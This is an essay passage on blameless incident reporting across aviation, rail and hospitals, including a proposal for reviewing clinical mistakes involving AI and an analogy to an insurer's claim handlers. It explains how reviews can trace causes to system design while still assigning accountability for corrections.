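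Researchers use these reports to find out why people lapse. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined a random sample of 1,299 reports and found that about 6% described failures of memory. They concluded that these failures come from how normal memory handles routine work and aren't a sign of low skill. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues used other reports to study poor monitoring. Because reporting is voluntary, the 6% doesn't show how often pilots forget things. People also can't report mistakes they never noticed, such as a handler missing the word "overnight", so the insurer would still need audits and seeded errors.

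Protected reporting conflicts with the demand that every careless act should have consequences. At 15 deviations per flight, an airline that punished each one would soon receive no honest reports and might run short of pilots. If an insurer disciplined handlers for every seeded error they missed, they would probably stop admitting mistakes, and the insurer would then know less about the errors that still got through.

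Accident investigators separate finding causes from assigning blame. RAIB does not establish blame or liability, and says that nobody should use its reports to do so. Other authorities can still investigate the driver. After a driver passed a red signal in the collision near Doncaster, RAIB traced his fatigue partly to a working pattern his employer had chosen and to weaknesses in how the employer managed fatigue. It recommended that the company improve its fatigue management and that medical assessments look for sleep disorders.

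Hospitals have a smaller version of this in morbidity and mortality meetings, where doctors discuss cases that went badly and what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar meetings for mistakes that involve AI. Staff would record what the AI received and produced, who used it and what they did next. Those at the meeting would then identify what triggered the problem, how it arose, how it affected the patient's care and what should change.

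One of Mui and colleagues' examples concerns methotrexate, which many patients must take weekly and which can be very dangerous if taken daily. A patient reports taking it daily and the AI accepts this. They recommend a fixed check on the frequency, a warning when outside records are incomplete and a pharmacist's review of risky repeat prescriptions. Their remedies for the other four examples also include a check on the prescription or the patient's risks. People at the meeting would use a human lapse to decide where to put a barrier, instead of telling the doctor to be more careful.

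The paper used its five cases as illustrations and did not show that these meetings make patients safer. Two clinicians classified the cases and agreed on all 20 judgements, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. People who helped to design a classification are likely to apply it in the same way, so their agreement is little evidence of how others would use it.

Mui and colleagues want the process to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". Each review would end with a correction, a deadline and the name of the person who has to make the correction. An honest mistake can then have consequences without punishment for the person who made it, which resolves much of the conflict but not all of it. A driver who cancels a warning by reflex needs a better warning, but one who resets the brakes and ignores the rule to call the signaller may need discipline, and the insurer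 will see cases that fall between the two.

Blameless review can also protect managers who don't want to change anything. Suppose reviewers at three meetings in a row trace an underpayment to handlers having only 63 seconds to read each claim, and the manager responsible for the target leaves it at 400 claims a day. By then the manager knows the cause and has had time to correct it, so the insurer would have a much better reason to discipline the manager than to discipline any of the handlers.
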